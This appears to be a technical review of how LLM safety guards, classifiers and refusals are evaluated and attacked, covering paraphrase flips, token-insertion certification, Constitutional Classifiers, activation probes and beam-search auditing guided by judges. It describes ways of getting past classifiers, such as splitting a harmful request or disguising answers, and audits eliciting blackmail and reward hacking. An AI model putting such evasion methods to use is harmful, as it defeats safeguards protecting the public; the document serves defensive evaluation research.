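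The label flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. Pinneri and Louizos report it separately for answers that the guard originally rated clearly unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or clearly safe (0.75 and above). They also tested styles, such as legalese and pirate talk, that the later training did not include. The table gives flip rates in per cent.

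| Guard model | Clearly unsafe | Clearly safe | Clearly safe, new styles | Same, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 0.80 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 0.06 | 18.9 | 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 0.77 | 49.4 | 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 0.58 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 0.49 | 11.5 | 10.2 |

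Ordinary paraphrasing rarely makes the guards flag a safe answer, but it often makes them accept an unsafe one. The figures for unsafe answers, 35.71% and 53.12%, may come from very few cases, since they match 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32. The paraphrases were written without using the guards' scores, so a search guided by those scores could find more paraphrases that change a guard's label.

Some of the flips may be correct. Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and the supposed paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised access, so there is some reason to score it differently. Pinneri and Louizos report in the main text that their filter was over 90% precise on very similar pairs, but their appendix gives a precision of 64% at the threshold they adopted. The share of bad paraphrases in their data could still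 be much lower than 36%, because most sentence pairs in the check were not equivalent, whereas a model asked to paraphrase usually produces something close.

### Training for consistency

To make the guards more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos retrain them to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. For paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, the training minimises the average of |pᵢ − t|, where t is a common target. The method uses no human labels, so the scores the guards learn depend on the choice of t.

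The simplest target is the mean, but the preferred rule converts the scores to log-odds and checks whether the middle half of the distribution is skewed. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the rule sets the target t at the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, it uses the 75th percentile, and if the spread is symmetric, it uses a point slightly below the middle, such as the 40th. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The mean is 0.39, but the two high scores skew the distribution upward, so the target is 0.15. Training then pulls the scores of those two paraphrases, which had passed as safe, down towards the unsafe verdict.

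Agreement among the guard's verdicts on paraphrases doesn't show that those verdicts are right, so the rule can work against the defender. If an answer is harmful but the guard detects this in only a few paraphrases, the target is still high, and the rule trains the guard to score those few as safe too.

Training cut the average flip rate by 58% in relative terms. For the larger Llama Guard, it fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. The average weights three groups of answers equally despite their different sizes, so it isn't the share of all answers that flip. Accuracy on a separate set of labelled answers rose by about 1.6 percentage points on average (Pinneri and Louizos report the relative change, 2.5%). Both ShieldGemma models remained below 50% accuracy on that set, even with more consistent verdicts.

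Using the mean as the target often reduced flips even more, but it did so by raising scores until some guards rated no answer clearly unsafe, and accuracy fell. This kind of robustness is trivial, because labels can't flip if every answer gets the same one.

On the new styles, the trained guards let fewer unsafe answers through in all six cases. But in three of the six, they also flagged a larger share of safe answers as unsafe in at least one restyled version.

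Flip rates by group can also fall without any change in the verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant to correct overconfidence. Scores stay on the same side of 0.5, so no verdict changes. But the flip rate for ambiguous answers fell from 50% to 3% on ShieldGemma, because the rescaling moved answers between groups. Testers comparing two guards should therefore keep the groups fixed or report the overall share of answers that flip.

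### A fixed set of prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, each submitted once. Most of the prompts came from public collections, and 145 were written for the test, many of them presenting a harmful request as business or research. The listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but the published accuracies fit a set of 1,445, with 935 harmful and 510 harmless. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the ten models.

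| Guard model | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8 | 78.0 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 88.0 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 65.7 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 97.3 | 21.8 | 51.1 | 24.8 |

Young concludes that all the models do substantially worse on new prompts. But the new set also has a much smaller share of harmless prompts, 10 of 145 compared with 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard that passes nearly everything will therefore score much lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

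The published figures allow a rough correction for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, depending on how many of the ten harmless new prompts it got right. Its 26-point drop therefore comes almost entirely from the change in the mix. Qwen3Guard-8B did get worse at catching harmful prompts, from about 90% of the public ones to only 29% to 36% of the new ones. That gap is far larger than the margin of error of about eight points.

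The cause of that gap is less clear. Young suggests that the model may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. The new prompts differ from the public ones in subject and explicitness as well as novelty, because they aren't rewordings of them. Some are also hard to label from the text alone. In one example, someone claiming to be a vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which a real vendor might ask too. Young's annotators nearly always agreed with each other, but even if two annotators agree that this prompt is an attack, a guard that sees only the text could reasonably pass it.

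Testing a guard on a fixed set of prompts shows which ones it misses, and the share it misses is a fair estimate for similar prompts submitted once. The test doesn't show the smallest edit that would get a blocked prompt past the guard, or how often an adversary would succeed by rewording blocked prompts and trying again. An adversary with several attempts would do at least as well as one with a single attempt, so the results for harmful prompts probably overstate how well the guard protects against repeated attempts.

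The test setup also affects the results. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template used to present the prompt, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by one point. Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases. Young counts a reply without a clear verdict as an error. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B gave the correct verdict on half of the harmful prompts but let only 12.5% through, so most of its errors were probably unclear replies. A system that blocks a prompt whenever the guard's reply is unclear would miss far fewer harmful prompts than the accuracy suggests, though it would also block more harmless ones.

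### Certification by enumeration

A defender can prove that no evasion exists for one narrow kind of edit. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who inserts tokens (words or word fragments) into a harmful request. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens removed. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these.

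To prove this, suppose the filter flags the original request, and the attacker inserts at most d tokens. One of the sets that the procedure removes is exactly the inserted tokens, and removing it restores the original request, which the filter flags. If each insertion costs 1, every request that the filter flags therefore has a minimal evasion cost greater than d.

The defender doesn't have to enumerate the attacker's options. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, inserting two tokens into a 98-token request can produce more than 4 trillion prompts. The defender has to check only 5,051 versions of the resulting 100-token prompt: the full text, 100 versions with one token removed, and 4,950 with two removed. The number of checks depends on where the attacker may insert tokens.

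| Insertions covered, for a received prompt of 100 tokens | Checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 2 tokens in any positions | 5,051 |
| Up to 3 tokens in any positions | 166,751 |
| Up to 6 tokens in any positions | 1.27 billion |

Kumar and colleagues ran the last kind of check with DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained as a filter. On harmless prompts, the check took an average of 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six, so these prompts must have been much shorter than 100 tokens.

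More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm, because a harmless prompt passes only if every version of it does. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in 1,000, independently each time, 5,051 checks would block more than 99% of harmless prompts. Even one error in 100,000 would block about 5%. In practice the errors are far from independent, and Kumar and colleagues had trained the filter on shortened versions of harmless prompts. It wrongly blocked none of 120 prompts when up to four tokens could be removed, and one when the limit was six. Llama 2, which had no such training, lost accuracy as the number of checks grew. Some alarms occur because removing a word makes a harmless prompt harmful. Without "not", "Which cleaning products should I not mix?" becomes a question that a filter might rightly flag.

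The certificate covers only requests that the filter catches when they are unaltered, which was 92% for Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT on 120 test prompts. It doesn't cover rewording, because removing tokens can't restore a word that the attacker has replaced. It also doesn't cover the second goal, making a harmless prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody would want to do this to their own prompt. That is true of a user's own words, but a prompt can also include a document that someone else wrote.

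They also tested a much faster defence without a guarantee, a greedy search for the tokens whose removal raises the harm score most. An attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to add had reduced the filter's detection rate to zero with 12 tokens. Nine rounds of greedy removal raised detection above 94% for up to 20 added tokens, blocked fewer than 4% of harmless prompts, and took under 0.06 seconds. But the attack had targeted only the filter, and an attacker who knows about the removal step could search for tokens that defeat both.

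### Classifiers in deployment

Developers can't list every way to reword a request, so they train classifiers on many examples and pay people to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which protects against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer as the model produces it. The classifiers' training data come from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what the model may and may not discuss. A language model writes examples for each rule, and the developers create more by paraphrasing these, translating them and applying known attack techniques.

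The main threat is a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards for most harmful requests in a field. In a test of a prototype that refused many harmless requests, 405 invited participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. None found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A later version refused over 95% of attacks held out from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised the share of traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

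Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two general weaknesses in the system. Attackers could split a harmful request into parts that looked harmless separately, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. In response, the researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt.

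Such attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. A prompt that gets past the filter but produces wrong answers is like altered malware that no longer runs. Cunningham and colleagues still expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced. To reduce this, the researchers put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, which passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the verdict combines the probe's score with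 that of a separate classifier.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The reduction in computation is clear, and Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1%. The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable per query, the last would still do this well by chance about one time in seven. The systems also guarded different models, and the test questions and payments changed between rounds.

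Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The two-stage cascade shows how much a failure to find one depends on who is searching. Participants in the paid programme found no attack that made the model answer all the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

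Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured from the first row of the table, and the two-stage cascade without a probe had an even lower refusal rate. The 0.05% figure is probably an upper bound on wrongful refusals, since some refused requests may have been harmful.

### Probes on long prompts

Google also uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that the two goals are especially hard to reconcile in this field because harmful requests closely resemble defensive security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming. They therefore give wrongful blocks the most weight when they set the threshold.

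The cascade passes a prompt if the probe's score is very low, blocks it if the score is very high, and sends the rest to a language model. When the language model handled about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. One version cost about a fiftieth as much as running the language model on every prompt.

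Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that many of them average a score over all tokens, which lets harmless text dilute a harmful passage. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each and all others score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 2, but in a prompt of 1,000 it is −0.94. Adding harmless code to malware can help it evade a classifier in a similar way. Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids the dilution, but then a single misleading token can trigger a false alarm, which is more likely in a long prompt. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues' best hand-designed probe takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over 16 tokens in training.

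These changes help with long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

### Wrongful blocks after release

A developer can also accept more wrongful blocks when a model is more dangerous. Anthropic did so with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with filters that send suspicious requests to an older model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch but got a normal answer shortly afterwards. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that an immunologist set off the filters with standard cancer terminology.

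Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger the switch. That figure can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. But at 0.05% per query, a session would need about 100 queries to have a 5% chance of a block. If the true share was close to 5%, the new filters were probably much stricter than the system tested in the winter. The anecdotes show that wrongful blocks happened, but they aren't enough to estimate how often.

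False alarms matter less when a classifier doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system, in use since June 2026, in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering and flags suspicious ones for review. On Fable 5, it finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of those with high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, which is tolerable for a review queue but would be a lot of refusals. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, so a rewording that evades both doesn't count as a miss.

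## Refusals in conversation: beam search guided by a judge or a probe

A language model can also refuse a harmful request itself, without a guard model. Testing these refusals is harder than testing a classifier, which returns one score for each input. The model returns text, which can vary for the same input, and a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether that text counts as a failure. A user can also keep talking after a refusal, and every turn adds a step to the search.

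### The same prompt can pass and fail

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four levels of randomness. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the result from all 20 only 92.5% of the time.

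Some of this variation comes from the judge. For the same Llama 3.1 8B answers, 32% of the prompts got inconsistent labels with one judge and 27% with another.

In conversation, a node in the edit graph passes the goal test with some probability, whereas in the earlier cases it either passed or didn't. The minimal evasion cost therefore depends on how often the tester requires the model to fail. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, a single query will probably get a refusal, but 20 queries have a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

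### A tree of conversations

Each node in a conversation graph is everything said so far, and each edge adds one user message and the model's reply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, point out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of turns. With only two possible messages per turn and one reply to each, 12 turns give 4,096 conversations.

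Fixed test conversations also go out of date. Huang and colleagues found that tests written for older models caught few or no failures in newer ones, though the newer models still had the same weaknesses. The team used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the user's messages, with a few thousand queries to the target. It succeeded 45% of the time at getting the target to abandon a correct answer when challenged, 19% on a memory task and 77% at jailbreaking.

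Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, have used tree search over prompts since 2023. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) applies beam search to whole conversations and compares it with Petri, a widely used auditing tool. In Petri, one language model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the target model's surroundings. A judge then scores how strongly the target showed the behaviour under test. The auditor follows one conversation at a time and chooses when to go back and try something else.

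The beam search instead keeps b conversations going at once. At each turn, the auditor proposes k next messages for each conversation, and the target replies to each message. A ranking rule then selects b of the resulting b × k conversations to keep.

Jao and Lampinen set b to 4 and k to 2, and ran each audit for 12 turns. Each audit therefore took 8 replies per turn, or 96 in total. Following every branch from a single start would have taken 8,190 replies.

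The tests covered 18 kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail, disregard for animal welfare and going along with a user's delusions. Most published work on jailbreaks measures only whether the model answers a harmful request, but the search works the same way for any behaviour a judge can score.

### Predicting where a conversation is heading

A conversation that will end badly can look harmless for several turns. Ranking conversations by their current score would drop it too early, so the search needs an estimate of what comes next. Jao and Lampinen use the value V of a conversation s, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

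V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (the mean or the maximum of V over the continuations tried),

where r(s) is the judge's score for the latest exchange, from 0 to 1. At the last turn, V is just that score.

Suppose the judge scores four successive exchanges 0, 0, 0.2 and 1. Calculated from the last exchange to the first, their values are 1, 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, 0.99 and 0.89. The first exchange scored 0 but has a value of 0.89 because of the scores that followed.

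To predict these values during a new audit, the researchers use a linear probe on the target's activations. Unlike the probes in the safety filters, which classified the current exchange, this one predicts later scores. To train it, they run audits, have a judge score every exchange, and calculate the values as above. They record the target's activations at one layer and average them over the words of each exchange to get a vector h. Then they choose weights w that minimise the squared error between w · h and V. Training doesn't change the target, and each behaviour has its own probe.

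The probe needs access to the model's internals because h is its only input. A company testing its own model has this access, as does anyone who downloads an open model. Testers who use a commercial interface usually get only text, so they have to rank conversations with a judge.

Like the heuristic in A*, the probe estimates the outcome of continuing from a given point, but it can be wrong in either direction, so it gives no guarantee. Its target, V, also differs slightly from what the study measures. V adds up scores over several turns, while the study reports the highest score that any exchange in the audit reached. A conversation that would score 0.5 on each of six exchanges has a value of 2.34, while one that would score 0 five times and then 1 has a value of 0.59, despite its higher peak.

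### Results

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout, and the targets were three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Five methods ran on the same scenarios, with ten audits for each combination of method, model and behaviour. The "random" version of beam search keeps four of the eight conversations at random. In the "judge" version, Claude Opus 4.8 forecasts how strongly the behaviour will appear in the coming turns. The Petri audits ran until they had used as many auditor and target tokens as the matching beam search. The table gives the average peak score.

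| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri audit | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, probe trained on mean values | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, probe trained on maximum values | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Random selection, which involves no ranking, accounts for about two thirds of the gain over Petri. At 12B, for example, it adds 0.15, and the better probe adds another 0.08. The probes' advantage over random selection is small but consistent. It averages 0.06 to 0.10 when compared behaviour by behaviour, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for both probes at all three sizes.

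Jao and Lampinen attribute the gain from random selection to breadth and to re-scoring the branches at every turn. Re-scoring can't explain the gain, because random selection ignores the scores. Breadth may explain it, and it may also help that the auditor no longer has to decide when to go back.

The probes and the judge perform about equally well, but the judge takes more computation. It requires three calls for each of the 96 replies, or 288 extra calls to a large model per audit. The probe, like those in the safety filters, adds almost no computation. Collecting and scoring the training conversations takes extra work, but the tester can reuse the probe.

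It made little difference whether the probe learned mean or maximum values. With only two continuations per conversation, as in the audits, the two are usually close. In theory, the choice can matter a lot. Suppose every continuation of conversation A scores 0.5, while one of ten continuations of conversation B scores 1 and the rest score 0. A has the higher mean (0.5 against 0.1), but B has the higher maximum (1 against 0.5). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) analyses a similar problem, in which a language model builds a text step by step. Given the exact best-case value of each partial text, beam search finds the best ending with a width of one. With average-case values, it can discard the best branch. In the paper's example of H steps, this happens at every width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), which is 32 for 12 steps.

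### Training a probe on another model's failures

A well-behaved model rarely produces the failures that a probe needs to learn from. Jao and Lampinen therefore took the scored conversations from audits of the smallest model, fed them to larger models and recorded the activations. Probes trained on these activations guided the search on the 12B and 27B models as effectively as probes trained on those models' own conversations. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, the search guided by these probes reached a peak score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection.

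All these models belong to one family, and nobody has tested the method on others. The researchers also tried only one way of averaging the activations and one discount, the 0.9 in the formula.

Probes can also learn to detect something other than the intended behaviour. In preliminary work, the researchers trained simpler probes to tell conversations with a behaviour from matched ones without it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two of these probes reached 0.94 on test conversations produced in the same way as their training data, but averaged 0.51 and 0.43 on conversations produced in other ways. One had apparently learned to recognise text length, and the other the style of the model that wrote the examples. Mixing several kinds of training examples reduced the problem.

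### How much depends on the proposals

Even with random selection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes every message with the target behaviour in mind, so the search picks at random only among conversations that are already good attempts. Randomly sampled messages would almost never lead to blackmail. Similarly, much of the random baselines' success in the Android experiments came from the available edits.

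No arm of the experiment used a different auditor, so the results don't show how much the proposals contribute. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) give some idea in *Audit tools of the trade*, which kept Petri's search the same and changed what the auditor could read beforehand. One test was for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, the average score in one pairing of auditor and target rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the effect. Giving the auditor a real codebase to imitate lowered the score in another pairing from 4.8 to 1.3.

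Those shifts are about 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, several times the probes' gain over random selection. They are the largest in the study, though, and Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they tested. Still, a tester with a weak auditor should probably improve the auditor's instructions before the ranking rule.

### Dead ends in prompt space

It's hard to tell from the audits why breadth helps, because the judge's errors and the target's randomness affect every score. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) study a search without either problem, which they use to learn what the features inside a language model represent. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to something in the text, such as a particular word or topic. The search looks for the prompt that activates a feature most strongly. The activation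 can be read directly from the model, so no judge is needed.

They first tested a standard method that swaps one token at a time, using gradients to choose promising replacements and keeping the best candidate. On 50 mostly difficult features, they ran it three times from each of two starting prompts. Runs from the same prompt differed only in their random choices, yet the gap between the best and worst result was typically 20% of the strongest activation known for the feature. Starting from a prompt written by a language model led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

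Both results suggest that the search often gets stuck in local minima, which are prompts that no single swap improves even though much better prompts exist elsewhere. Prompt space seems to have many of these dead ends, like the one in the three-edit example at the start of this report.

ADAPT runs several separate beam searches, then swaps tokens to improve the results. It divides the candidates into three groups and reserves places for the best in each, so one group can't crowd out the others. It found a stronger activation than the gradient method for 70.4% of 486 features, and beat plain beam search on 84.0%. An evolutionary method that chose survivors from a single pool did worse than ADAPT on 78.6%. Cardoso and colleagues attribute this to its pool quickly filling with minor variations of one prompt. They tested only one model, with 2 billion parameters, and didn't run ADAPT without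 the separate groups, so the groups may account for only part of the improvement.

The beam search over conversations has no such protection. When b is 4 and k is 2, the whole beam can share the same opening after two turns, because the four survivors can all descend from two conversations, and those two from one. Reserving a place for each of two or three different openings would prevent this, but Jao and Lampinen didn't try it.

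### How a search exploits its judge

Suppose a judge wrongly reports a success for 1% of harmless replies. That sounds accurate, but a search that tries 500 independent candidates, all of them harmless, has a

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

chance of finding at least one "success". If the search stops at the first one, it will almost always report that it broke the model.

The candidates in a real search aren't independent, because many are variations of one another. This can leave fewer separate chances for an error. But a search that ranks candidates by the judge's score moves towards the kinds of reply that the judge gets wrong, and can then find many more of them.

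This happened to Rainbow Teaming, an automated red-teaming system from 2024. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that its evaluator began to classify safe replies as unsafe, and the search favoured the prompts that produced those replies. The developers switched to a judge that compares two replies instead of scoring each one separately, which was harder to exploit.

Even without a search, most reported successes can be false when real ones are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to this problem. If a share π of all attempts truly succeed, and the judge flags a share η of those and a share φ of the rest, then the share of flagged attempts that are real is

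πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ).

If 1% of attempts are real jailbreaks (π), and a scorer flags 90% of those (η) and 1% of the rest (φ), only 48% of the flagged attempts are real. The paper estimates that φ is about 30% for simple scorers that look for certain phrases, which lowers the figure to 3%. In one of its tests, most of the reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

The same effect may have influenced the comparison with Petri. The reported score is the highest that any reply received, so each additional reply is another chance for the judge to give too high a score. If 1% of harmless replies wrongly got a top score, an audit with 96 replies would contain at least one such error 62% of the time, and an audit with 30 replies 26% of the time. Matching the number of tokens doesn't guarantee the same number of replies. This is less of a concern for the probes' advantage over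 random selection, because both used 96 replies.

But the probes were trained on a judge's scores, so they may reproduce its mistakes. In the Gemma 4 31B experiment, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the final scores, and the probes still beat random selection by 0.11. This only partly addresses the concern, because both judges are Claude models and may share some errors.

### How reliable judges are

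*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures judges' errors against human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. One judge, StrongREJECT, selected the replies that it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these. They found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups and gives 78%.)

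The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Changing the threshold for one judge, JailJudge, did not help, because it could hardly rank harmful replies above harmless ones.

The title overstates the problem for judges in general. StrongREJECT had already flagged all the test replies, rightly or wrongly, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Accuracy on all replies would be much higher. But a search reports only the flagged replies, so accuracy on those is what matters for it.

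The errors also change which attack looks best. The Best-of-N attack submits up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed. People rated the flagged replies about as harmful in the late stages of the attacks as in the early ones, which suggests that the later stages mostly found more ways past the refusal or the judge.

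Multiplying by the confirmed share makes sense if the search stops at the first flagged reply. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies to the same request, because at least one is then more likely to be harmful. With 22% confirmed, one flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful, and ten have a 92% chance of including a harmful one if the errors are independent. But a judge that misreads one reply to a request may misread the others in the same way, so ten flagged replies can be much weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

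Adding more judges has the same weakness. In the paper, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were wrong. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. If the judges' errors had been independent, that accuracy would have stayed at its usual level of just over 50%.

### Rescoring the finalists

The usual remedy is to guide the search with one judge and have another judge, or people, check the reported results. In the example with 500 harmless candidates, adding a second judge that also errs 1% of the time lowers the chance of reporting a false success from 99.3% to 4.9% if the two judges' errors are unrelated. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's errors, the chance is still 92%. The second judge should therefore differ from the first as much as possible, and it should not be used to guide the search or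 train a probe.

Changing how a single judge works is not enough. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tests judges that must answer a question before they see a candidate's answer, to keep a persuasive presentation from swaying them. The search converges on the judge's own answer, even when that answer is wrong.

*AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents connected to business software, used a second judge to check the first. Claude Haiku had served as both attacker and judge, so it might have favoured its own attacks. GPT-5.4 rescored 178 stored attempts and found harm in 89 of the 92 that Haiku had flagged and in 11 of the 86 that it had not. This is evidence against favouritism, but it is weaker evidence about large searches, because the run made only about two attempts per scenario and judge errors had few chances to accumulate.

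People remain the best check on the replies a judge marks as successes, and there are usually few enough to read. A judge with a 1% error rate will wrongly mark about five of 500 harmless replies as successes. Reading those and any real successes takes far less time than reading all 500.

Rescoring a stored reply doesn't show whether the target would give it again, and a search over a model with random output also selects replies that scored well by chance. The tester can keep the conversation up to the last user message and sample the next reply another 20 times. If the failure appears in three of them, its rate from that point is about 15%, though with so few samples the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%. Replaying the whole conversation from the start gives a lower and more realistic figure for an ordinary user, because the earlier replies can change too. The tester has to write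 new messages for these replays, since the old ones may no longer fit what the target has said.
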